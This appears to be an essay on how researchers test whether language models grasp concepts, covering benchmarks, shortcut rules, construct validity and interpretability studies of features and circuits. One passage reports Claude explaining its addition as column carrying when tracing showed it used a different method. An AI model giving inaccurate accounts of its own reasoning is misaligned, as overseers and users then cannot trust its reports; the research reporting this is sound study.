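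HANS is now mostly of historical interest, though small models still struggle with it. Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion parameters, scored 52.3 percent in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave HANS and four similar tests to larger models, and the bigger ones clearly did better on nearly all of the tests. On most of the tests, the models did poorly until the prompt included at least one solved example, so the format of the task caused part of their difficulty.

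Newer models can also pass conflict items, which counts in their favour. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 14 models short arguments whose logical validity could conflict with how believable they were. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct 99.6 percent of the time, which it could not have achieved by accepting whatever sounded plausible. The paper also marked the same answers against believability labels, found that they agreed only about half the time, and concluded that such models struggle to judge plausibility. But if the two sets of labels are unrelated, the score doesn't support that conclusion, because a model that judged validity perfectly would also match about 50 percent of the believability labels.

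### Invented concepts and fresh questions

A tester can prevent a model from recalling past verdicts by inventing a concept. For example, a number could be called *trellish* if deleting its first digit leaves a prime. No training text classifies 413 as trellish, so a model that gets it right must have worked it out from the definition. The goggles test relies on the same idea, since the animal has never seen how people in those goggles behave.

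Other rival accounts remain even when the tester invents the concept. Suppose the tester teaches "trellish" by example instead, giving 17, 23 and 45 as trellish numbers and 18, 24 and 49 as numbers that aren't. A model could learn the rule "ends in 2, 3, 5 or 7", which fits all six. That rule would fail on 211, which is trellish because removing the first digit leaves 11, a prime, and on 133, which isn't because 33 is 3 × 11. A test with an invented concept also measures how well a model learns something new, which may not be what the tester wants to know. It would reveal little about a model's concept of deception, for example.

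New questions about an old concept keep the test on that concept and prevent a model from reciting a stored answer. But the model can still adapt an answer to a similar question or use a shortcut. BERT passed an ordinary test made up of sentences it had never seen in training. The word-overlap rule worked on those sentences too, because the same process had produced them and the training sentences. It therefore matters more that the new questions break the pattern of the old ones than that the model hasn't seen them before.

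### Close variants

Asking the same thing repeatedly with small changes also makes a test harder to pass by luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four versions, which differ in names, order or layout. The team publishes only 112 of the questions. It ran each of 18 models on every question six times.

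The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try. The team then estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent by that standard.

If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The real models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which is hard to explain as slips.

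Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail such tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. One of their reasons is that the best models almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right. This is weak evidence, because a guesser with a one-in-five chance on each question would do the same 97 percent of the time. The pattern of failures is better evidence. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family, it usually made them all on just one of the four versions. A model that couldn't count, for example, should have failed several versions.

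Even so, there are other alternatives besides slips. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although checkers had judged that it had the same logic as the others. That version may have been an unplanned conflict item, on which a shortcut common to many models fails, or its details may have been harder to work out. Misreading pictures caused about 73 percent of all wrong answers in the study, which means much of the exam tests an auxiliary demand. In another 8 percent, the models solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of dealing with the details they were given, which looks more like recall.

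The study doesn't show that people are more consistent. Four people tried one version from each family, once, and got 91 percent right on the families that the team kept. If their errors were independent, a person who tried all four versions once would get them all right only about 68 percent of the time. The team also chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so 86 percent isn't an estimate of everyday reliability.

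Testing a model on close variants of a question rules out luck and memorized answers that depend on one wording. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on every variant. For example, a model that calls every odd number prime would always be right if asked a hundred times each whether 17, 19, 23 and 29 are prime. Requiring a model to use one rule in several ways, as in the grid puzzles, varies more than the wording and gives such a shortcut more chances to fail.

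### Proofs that nobody had written

The best evidence against recall comes from mathematics, where a system can answer a question whose answer no one knew. Kelly and colleagues mention two such results from late 2026. In September, OpenAI announced formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other, reported in November, used Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, to formalize the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

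No training text contained these proofs, so the systems can't have recalled them. Checking the proofs also rules out text that merely resembles a proof. A system that only retrieved stored answers would have practically no chance of producing a correct new proof. One such proof is therefore stronger evidence against the retrieval account than any number of correct answers to yes-or-no questions about familiar primes.

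It is less clear what the system did instead. It may have combined techniques from many published proofs, which is a looser kind of retrieval. Mathematicians also build on other people's techniques, and choosing the right ones for a problem nobody had solved is a large part of what we mean by mathematical understanding. Or the system may have made a huge number of attempts and kept the one the checker accepted, in which case the proof is evidence about the model, the search and the checker together. Blind search alone could not have found the proof, because a proof of 100 steps with ten options at each would have 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Something has to pick out the promising steps, and the finished proof doesn't show what that is or how much of the choosing people did.

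A proof is also only one use of a concept. A system that proves a new theorem about primes clearly can reason about primes, but it might still be wrong about whether 9,991 is prime when asked for an instant answer. The theorem is even weaker evidence about the system's concept of belief.

### A test's place among other tests

A test can eliminate every rival on the tester's list and still have the wrong name. Someone who calls her test "reasoning" needs grounds for thinking that it measures reasoning, and not just skill at number puzzles. This is the problem of construct validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three answers to it from psychology:

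- Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in the ability cause differences in the scores.
- Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether there is enough evidence for the conclusions that people draw from a score and the uses they make of it.
- Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other abilities and to test results.

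Freiesleben finds Borsboom's standard too demanding for language models, because researchers looking inside them have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. He thinks Messick and Kane's approach gives too little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He therefore recommends following Cronbach and Meehl's approach in four steps.

Before writing any questions, the tester draws a network that links the ability she wants to measure to the narrow tasks it involves and to other abilities. For reasoning, the narrow tasks would include continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism and planning several moves ahead. In people, good reasoning tends to go with good working memory and has little to do with emotional intelligence, so the network would include those relations too. Next, she builds a benchmark for each narrow task and checks that the questions represent the task,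 that the scores agree with other tests of it, and that they predict the outcomes she wants to use them for. She then combines the task scores and compares them across many models to see whether the expected relations hold. Finally, she resolves any conflicts between the network and the results.

A network for the concept of belief would presumably link false-belief questions to true-belief questions. The large gap between the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini on the two kinds would then have pointed to a possible problem, even if nobody had thought of the rule the model seemed to follow. This is an advantage over the four-step procedure for separating rival accounts, which requires someone to name the rule first.

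Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, shows how often such relations fail. Coreference is the link between expressions for the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he". Tests of coreference ranked the same models differently, partly because the test makers had defined it in different ways. Anyone who used only one of those tests would have drawn conclusions that the others didn't support.

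When test scores disagree with the network, either could be wrong. Some models seem to be very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, which may mean that the tests are bad or that the two abilities aren't connected in models as they are in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since test design in this field is young. He starts from a network based on people because users will take "reasoning" to mean what it means for a person. Both choices are sensible, but together they could let testers dismiss any result that counts against the human network. A tester who blames the test should therefore be able to point to a specific defect.

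A statistical alternative is to analyze the scores with *factor models*, which psychologists often use to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why people who do well on one test do well on certain others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this method gives misleading results for language models because larger models do better at nearly everything. A factor model that leaves out size tends to find one dominant "ability" that is mostly size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age among schoolchildren, and an analyst who left out age might conclude that they reflect a single talent. Methods that predict scores from size account for its effect but ignore measurement error.

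Kearns combines the two in a statistical model where a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with room for error. On a large public collection of results, this removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better, after adjusting for the complexity of each statistical model. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than the size-based method did. This is good evidence that allowing for size matters. A tester following Freiesleben should also allow for it, or almost any two abilities will appear to be related. The results don't show that the factors deserve names like "reasoning", which would still require a theory of what reasoning is.

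Neither approach would detect a shortcut that every model shares. If all the models only distinguished odd numbers from even ones, their scores on several badly designed tests of primes would still agree closely.

### One answer with two meanings

Sometimes a test fails to separate accounts because one of its answers can mean two things. NormAd-ETI is a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about everyday manners in 75 countries. The model judges whether someone's action was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Depending on the version, the prompt includes a specific rule of etiquette, a country and a general value, or only a country.

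Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined how the benchmark's makers produced the "neither" cases. The makers paired a story with a rule from a different culture, so "neither" was supposed to mean that the rule doesn't apply, but the prompt doesn't state this. In one case, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. When the prompt gives only the name of a country instead of the rule, a model that answers that thanking your host is acceptable gets no credit.

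Writing the intended concept as a program would have exposed the problem, because the program needs the rule to decide whether the rule applies, and the country version doesn't supply it. Writing a rival account as a program would also have helped. A program with a complete list of every country's manners, but no way to judge relevance, would get all 1,818 "acceptable" and "unacceptable" cases right and all 797 others wrong, for a score of 69.5 percent. The best of the seven models that Singh and colleagues tested scored only 65.3 percent in the country version.

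They then split the question in two. One version asked only whether the rule applied, and the other asked only whether the action was acceptable. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score for whether the rule applied fell from 0.63 when models were shown the rule to 0.05 when they were shown only the country. The average for whether the action was acceptable fell from 0.88 to 0.53. The original score hid this difference because a model could do fairly well overall by judging acceptability and ignoring whether the rule applied.

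When the rule was in view, explaining what "neither" meant also raised the share of "neither" cases the models recognised from 47 to 80 percent. But a sentence that only permitted the answer, without defining it, raised the share to 66 percent, so more than half of the gain may have come from permission. Without that control, the whole gain would have looked like better understanding of the question.

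Splitting the question worked cleanly only for the two strongest models. When shown the rule, the five small models were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call it irrelevant if the action broke it than if the action followed it. The strong models showed almost no difference. The small models' judgments of relevance still depended partly on whether the action was right or wrong, so asking about two ideas separately doesn't guarantee that a model will treat them separately.

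### Rivals that nobody has named

All of these designs depend on a researcher thinking of the shortcuts to test. McCoy and colleagues tested the three they had thought of. Software can now help find shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search that combines varied suggestions with statistical checks, and it finds rules that a search for single telltale words would miss, such as ones based on the relative length of two sentences. After ordinary training, BERT got about 10 percent of HANS's word-overlap conflict items right. After training that discounted the shortcuts the search had found, it got about 54 percent right. This is a large improvement but barely better than guessing, and the result varied a lot between runs.

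A tester can also add questions chosen at random from the whole range she cares about, which requires no theory of what might go wrong. The model in the opening example passed all twelve numbers by dividing only by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and calling everything else prime. About one number in ten below 10,000 is a composite that this model would call prime. Fifty random numbers from that range would almost certainly include one, even if the tester had never thought of the model's rule. But if a rule failed on only one number in a thousand, fifty random numbers would miss the failures 95 percent of the time, and a tester who hadn't imagined the rule would have no reason to look where it fails.

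## What evidence from inside the model adds

When two explanations of how a model works predict the same answer to every question, researchers can tell them apart only by examining the model's internal steps. Every number involved in producing an answer is in a computer's memory, where researchers can copy or change it, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

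A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and models seem to represent many concepts as directions in that space, which researchers call *features*. The further a list lies in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more strongly the model treats the text as being about the bridge.

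The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a *probe*, a small separate program trained to predict labels from the activations alone. A researcher records the activations for many inputs she has already labelled, such as numbers she knows to be prime or composite, and trains the probe on them. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs well, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

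A probe only finds what the researcher looks for. To find features she hasn't thought of, she can train a second network to reconstruct the activations using a few active units out of a very large set, and see which texts activate each unit most. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a team used this method to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge in different languages, under different descriptions and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge.

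Researchers can also *intervene* by changing the model's activations partway through its computation and observing how the answer changes. In one experiment, researchers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, and the model replied that it was the bridge. A probe could have found the feature but could not have shown that it affects what the model writes.

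Changing a model's internal activity can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have recalled a similar sentence, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found active features for Texas, although the word "Texas" isn't in the question. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This wouldn't be expected if the model had only linked "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two steps, so both explanations were partly right.

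### Two ways to add on a dial

Some of the clearest work of this kind is on small networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, and argued that small changes in a network's design led it to learn a different algorithm.

Both algorithms first place the numbers around a circle. The *Clock* algorithm then adds their angles. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, the position of 1.

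The *Pizza* algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which falls inside the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 on the dial, so their midpoints share a line. The network can therefore work out the sum from which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. This doesn't work for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums differ.

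Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score, and the network picks the candidate with the highest. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores for a + b are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas give their highest value when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the second formula depends only on how far apart a and b are. It gets close to zero when they are nearly opposite, but never reaches zero because no two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite. In principle, then, the two algorithms always choose the same answer, and no one could tell them apart from the answers alone.

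Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. Their measure is 0 if the score depends only on that distance and approaches 1 if distance makes no difference. One network got 0.17 and the other 0.85, as expected if the first used Pizza and the second used Clock. Real networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so one circle can make up for another's errors. When the researchers removed all but one circle from the first network, it got 32.8 percent of sums right and failed completely at certain distances, which also fits Pizza.

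In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these two algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the number that fits all the groups. This resembles finding a number below 91 from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only such number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

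Several of the same researchers downloaded two of the original networks for *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the neurons by the circle each one worked with and examined each group as a whole. The supposed Clock network contained the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. The researchers found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock algorithm, though possible, doesn't arise naturally.

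This is strong evidence that the two networks begin in the same way, since it comes from the networks in dispute. But the 2023 measurements found a large difference in how the scores depended on distance, so part of the disagreement is about how much two computations must differ to count as different algorithms. Anyone who applies the computation-matching standard to models faces the same question. For example, two pupils who add in columns are using the same method for most purposes, even if one writes the carried digit at the top and the other writes it at the bottom.

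### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path roughly estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

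When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 it had given in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. They think the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its settings to produce right answers. A tester who followed Leyton-Brown and Shoham's advice would have credited the model with the procedure it described, which it hadn't used.

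Claude may still understand carrying, since it described the school method correctly and might well use it when it can write out the steps. Its own method is also used beyond explicit addition problems. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active when the model reads tables of astronomical measurements and has to predict the minute at which an observation ends. It is also active in academic citations, where the year of publication follows from the year the journal began and the volume number. In one citation the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general it is rather than how human, and by that standard this evidence counts in the model's favour.

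These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what was happening inside the model.

### Three fingers and the digit 3

If a system has a single concept of three, one might expect its internal activity to have something in common whether it is shown three dots, three raised fingers or a handwritten 3. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for this common activity in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. These encoders aren't language models, but models that process both images and text often use them.

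The researchers used four settings: dots, fingers, handwritten digits and computer-drawn spheres. In each setting, they paired images of "two" with similar images of "three" and recorded how the list of numbers changed. If the changes mostly point the same way, the encoder has a "two to three" direction for that setting. They then tried each setting's direction on the other three, for a total of 12 checks.

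The *fragmentation score* is the share of these checks in which the direction fits the new setting no better than it fits random pairs of images. It ranges from 0, when every direction carries over to every other setting to some detectable degree, to 1, when none does.

| | Two to three | Clean to dirty |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder trained on labelled images | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0 | 0.08 |

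Across all the encoders and ten different changes, the researchers found a consistent direction within a setting 99.1 percent of the time, but it carried over to another setting only 52.2 percent of the time. The direction for "two to three" carried over 46.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent for "dog to horse" and 94.6 percent for "young to old", presumably because a horse's shape and an old person's wrinkles look similar in any setting. Encoders with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have directions that carried over better.

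CLIP's score of 0 is less impressive than it sounds. The underlying measure is 1 when two changes point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the change from two to three, CLIP's values ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within settings but only from 0.08 to 0.29 between settings. Its directions for fingers and digits overlap more than chance would produce, but they are far from identical. The score also depends on how many images the researchers use. With a larger sample, they could detect weaker overlaps, which would lower the score even if the encoder stayed the same.

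A high score is also hard to interpret. The study examined only the encoder's final output, and a system built on top of it could learn that two different directions both mean "one more". Similarly, people learn that the word "three" and the numeral 3 mean the same number, and the difference in how the two look does not show that those people had no concept of three.

### Puzzles grouped by what to do

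Mondorf and colleagues similarly asked whether the activity of a model that solves grid puzzles groups the puzzles by the concept that the test is named after. Because software generated their puzzles, each came with four labels. Suppose a grid contains a hollow yellow rectangle and several small objects, and the rule is to turn the objects inside the rectangle green. The *layout* is the arrangement of the grid, the *selector* is picking out the objects inside the rectangle, the *action* is recolouring them, and the *concept* is "inside and outside".

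The researchers recorded each model's activations just after it read a puzzle's three demonstrations, and averaged them over eight sets of demonstrations of the same rule. They calculated how often a puzzle's average activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same label than to those of a puzzle with a different label. Chance would give 50 percent. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, at the layer where grouping by action was strongest, and for a small network trained only on these puzzles.

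| | Action | Concept | Layout | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Small network | 86.2% | 70.8% | 57.1% | 54.8% |

Because puzzles with the same action might look alike, the researchers compared only puzzles with visually similar grids. Qwen's figure for action fell only slightly, to 71.6 percent. A comparison based on the grids' visual properties alone gave about 60 percent.

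Two puzzles about moving objects tend to be close together inside the model even if one is labelled "inside and outside" and the other "above and below". This doesn't mean the model confuses the two concepts, because solving a puzzle requires both the action and the rule for selecting which objects it applies to, and either is a sensible basis for grouping puzzles. The labels also overlap, since half of the 16 concepts are actions, such as "move to boundary". A measure of overall distance could miss a clear "inside" feature if that feature made up only a small part of the model's activity.

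Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the models use these groupings to solve puzzles. They suggest testing this by shifting a model's activity towards one group and seeing whether the model then applies that group's operation.

### Whether a patchwork can be a concept

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings from inside language models support talk of understanding, and they distinguish three kinds:

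- *Conceptual understanding* is having a feature that connects the different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* is having connections between features that reflect facts, such as a link between Michael Jordan and basketball.
- *Principled understanding* is having a compact procedure that covers many facts. Their main example is a network that at first only memorised its training sums. Much later in training, it suddenly became accurate on sums it had never seen, while its internal workings became simpler.

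In their view, models reach all three kinds but keep using cruder mechanisms alongside them. Their later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), develops this view with the image of a jury whose members change every morning. Each new panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others only count how often a name comes up. The jury gives one verdict even though no juror grasps the whole case.

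Queloz and Beckmann think a patchwork like this can amount to understanding. They say a model understands what it is doing when its answer comes from *sound circuitry*, meaning internal parts that mirror the structure of the subject, not by accident, and closely enough to give right answers. The parts must also suit the case and control the answer, but each may be crude by itself. Neither Claude's rough estimate nor its rule about last digits can produce 95 alone, but together they do. Finding a crude rule inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding.

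Their view also helps to explain some failures. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. They concluded that it had no true map of the city, because it often failed when forced to take detours and some of its routes implied impossible streets. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the network's activations. The network's errors came from a step that locates the taxi on the map. They suggest that something similar may explain why GPT-4o could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but not complete one. The relevant mechanism may have been present but overridden by others. This is still a guess, because the behavioural evidence is also consistent with the mechanism being missing.

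One objection is that a concept is supposed to connect its uses. We expect someone who understands rhyme to use the same understanding to explain it, write a poem and spot a bad line. Queloz and Beckmann drop this requirement for models and treat explaining and doing as separate abilities. A follower of Brandom could reply that they now mean something different by "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann would accept that, since they set out to revise the concept so that people can use it to decide when to trust an answer. But people also use a model's explanations to predict what it will do, and the revised concept doesn't support those predictions unless someone has checked that the two abilities are connected.

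If a collection of crude parts can understand, it isn't obvious why an enormous table like Block's conversation machine can't. The definition excludes the table because looking up an entry doesn't use how the facts in the subject relate to each other. But Claude's rule about last digits is itself a small table, so there is no sharp line between a patchwork that contains tables and one made only of tables.

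The best way to decide particular cases may be to check how much different uses of a concept rely on the same parts of the model. Claude uses the same feature to add 6 and 9 in plain sums, citations and astronomical tables, which is a good reason to credit it with one ability to add. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes eight months after June. An encoder whose "two to three" direction for fingers is unrelated to its "two to three" direction for digits is more like a system with several narrow concepts. Researchers can test for sharing by disabling a part of the model and checking whether the different uses all fail.

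### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can find information that plays almost no part in a model's answers. Zhong's supposed Pizza network had six visible circles in its internal representation of the numbers. Three of them were enough to get 99.7 percent of sums right, while the other three gave only 16.7 percent by themselves. A researcher who read the numbers off those other three would have found a method that had little influence on the network's answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to make up for the weaknesses of the main ones and later fell out of use.

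Even without such leftovers, a successful probe is weaker evidence than it looks. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, any system that predicts text well will have some internal activity that correlates with what the text is about. A probe for "false belief" might succeed by detecting mentions of boxes and people leaving rooms, which tend to appear in stories about false beliefs. A failed probe doesn't prove much either, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

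### Several explanations of one network

Researchers usually hope to go beyond single features, find a *circuit* (a small part of the network that does a particular job), and work out its algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for such explanations always pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

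One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A program could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, and answer yes if either is true.

The researchers found many circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own, and several consistent interpretations of what the neurons in a single circuit were computing. They also used interventions to test proposed algorithms. They copied part of the network's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, then checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each at more than one place in the network.

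Some of these results needn't conflict, because a network may contain several circuits that can do the same job. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 study that ran twenty searches for the circuit behind one of GPT-2's abilities and found several circuits with little overlap. But when two readings assign different intermediate steps to the same neurons and fit the evidence equally well, spare circuits don't explain why. The evidence again underdetermines the interpretation, even though it comes from inside the model.

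How far this result applies to large models is unclear. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to make the two algorithms disagree. Addition with 59 numbers has 3,481 possible inputs, and the formulas for Clock and Pizza predict different scores for many of them. On the other hand, Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate only because their networks were tiny. Someone who studies a large model tests only a few explanations, and an untested one might do as well.

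### Where interventions stop

Interventions inside a model help rule out explanations of its behavior, because a correct explanation must account for how its answers change as well as for its ordinary answers. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. When they suppressed the model's internal feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, it suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem, the other diagnosis active inside the model. We would not expect this change if the model only matched symptom words to other symptom words.

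A model may be using a component even if suppressing it makes no difference to the output. GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When researchers suppress one of the components that copy the name, others in later layers take over. Researchers would have to suppress these backups too to show that the first component was irrelevant.

A change in the answer can also mislead, because a strong enough intervention may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Holding a feature at ten times its maximum activation shows what the feature can do, but not necessarily what it normally does. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed a stronger intervention when they replaced Texas with a place that wasn't a US state. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism.

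The explanations also come from a stand-in network that imitates Claude imperfectly, and the researchers label the gaps as errors. The method guarantees that some effects of an intervention will agree with the stand-in, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more modest aim, under which an explanation only has to let us predict what the model will do or control it. That is often enough for a tester, because looking inside the model can reveal a rival account that she hadn't thought of. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably judged whether film reviews were favourable. Researchers who looked inside found that it relied partly on the actors' names, because some names appeared mostly in good reviews in the training data and others mostly in bad ones. A tester who knows this can write a conflict item without looking inside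 the model again, by changing the actor's name and leaving the rest of the review the same. Changing the name often changed this model's verdict.
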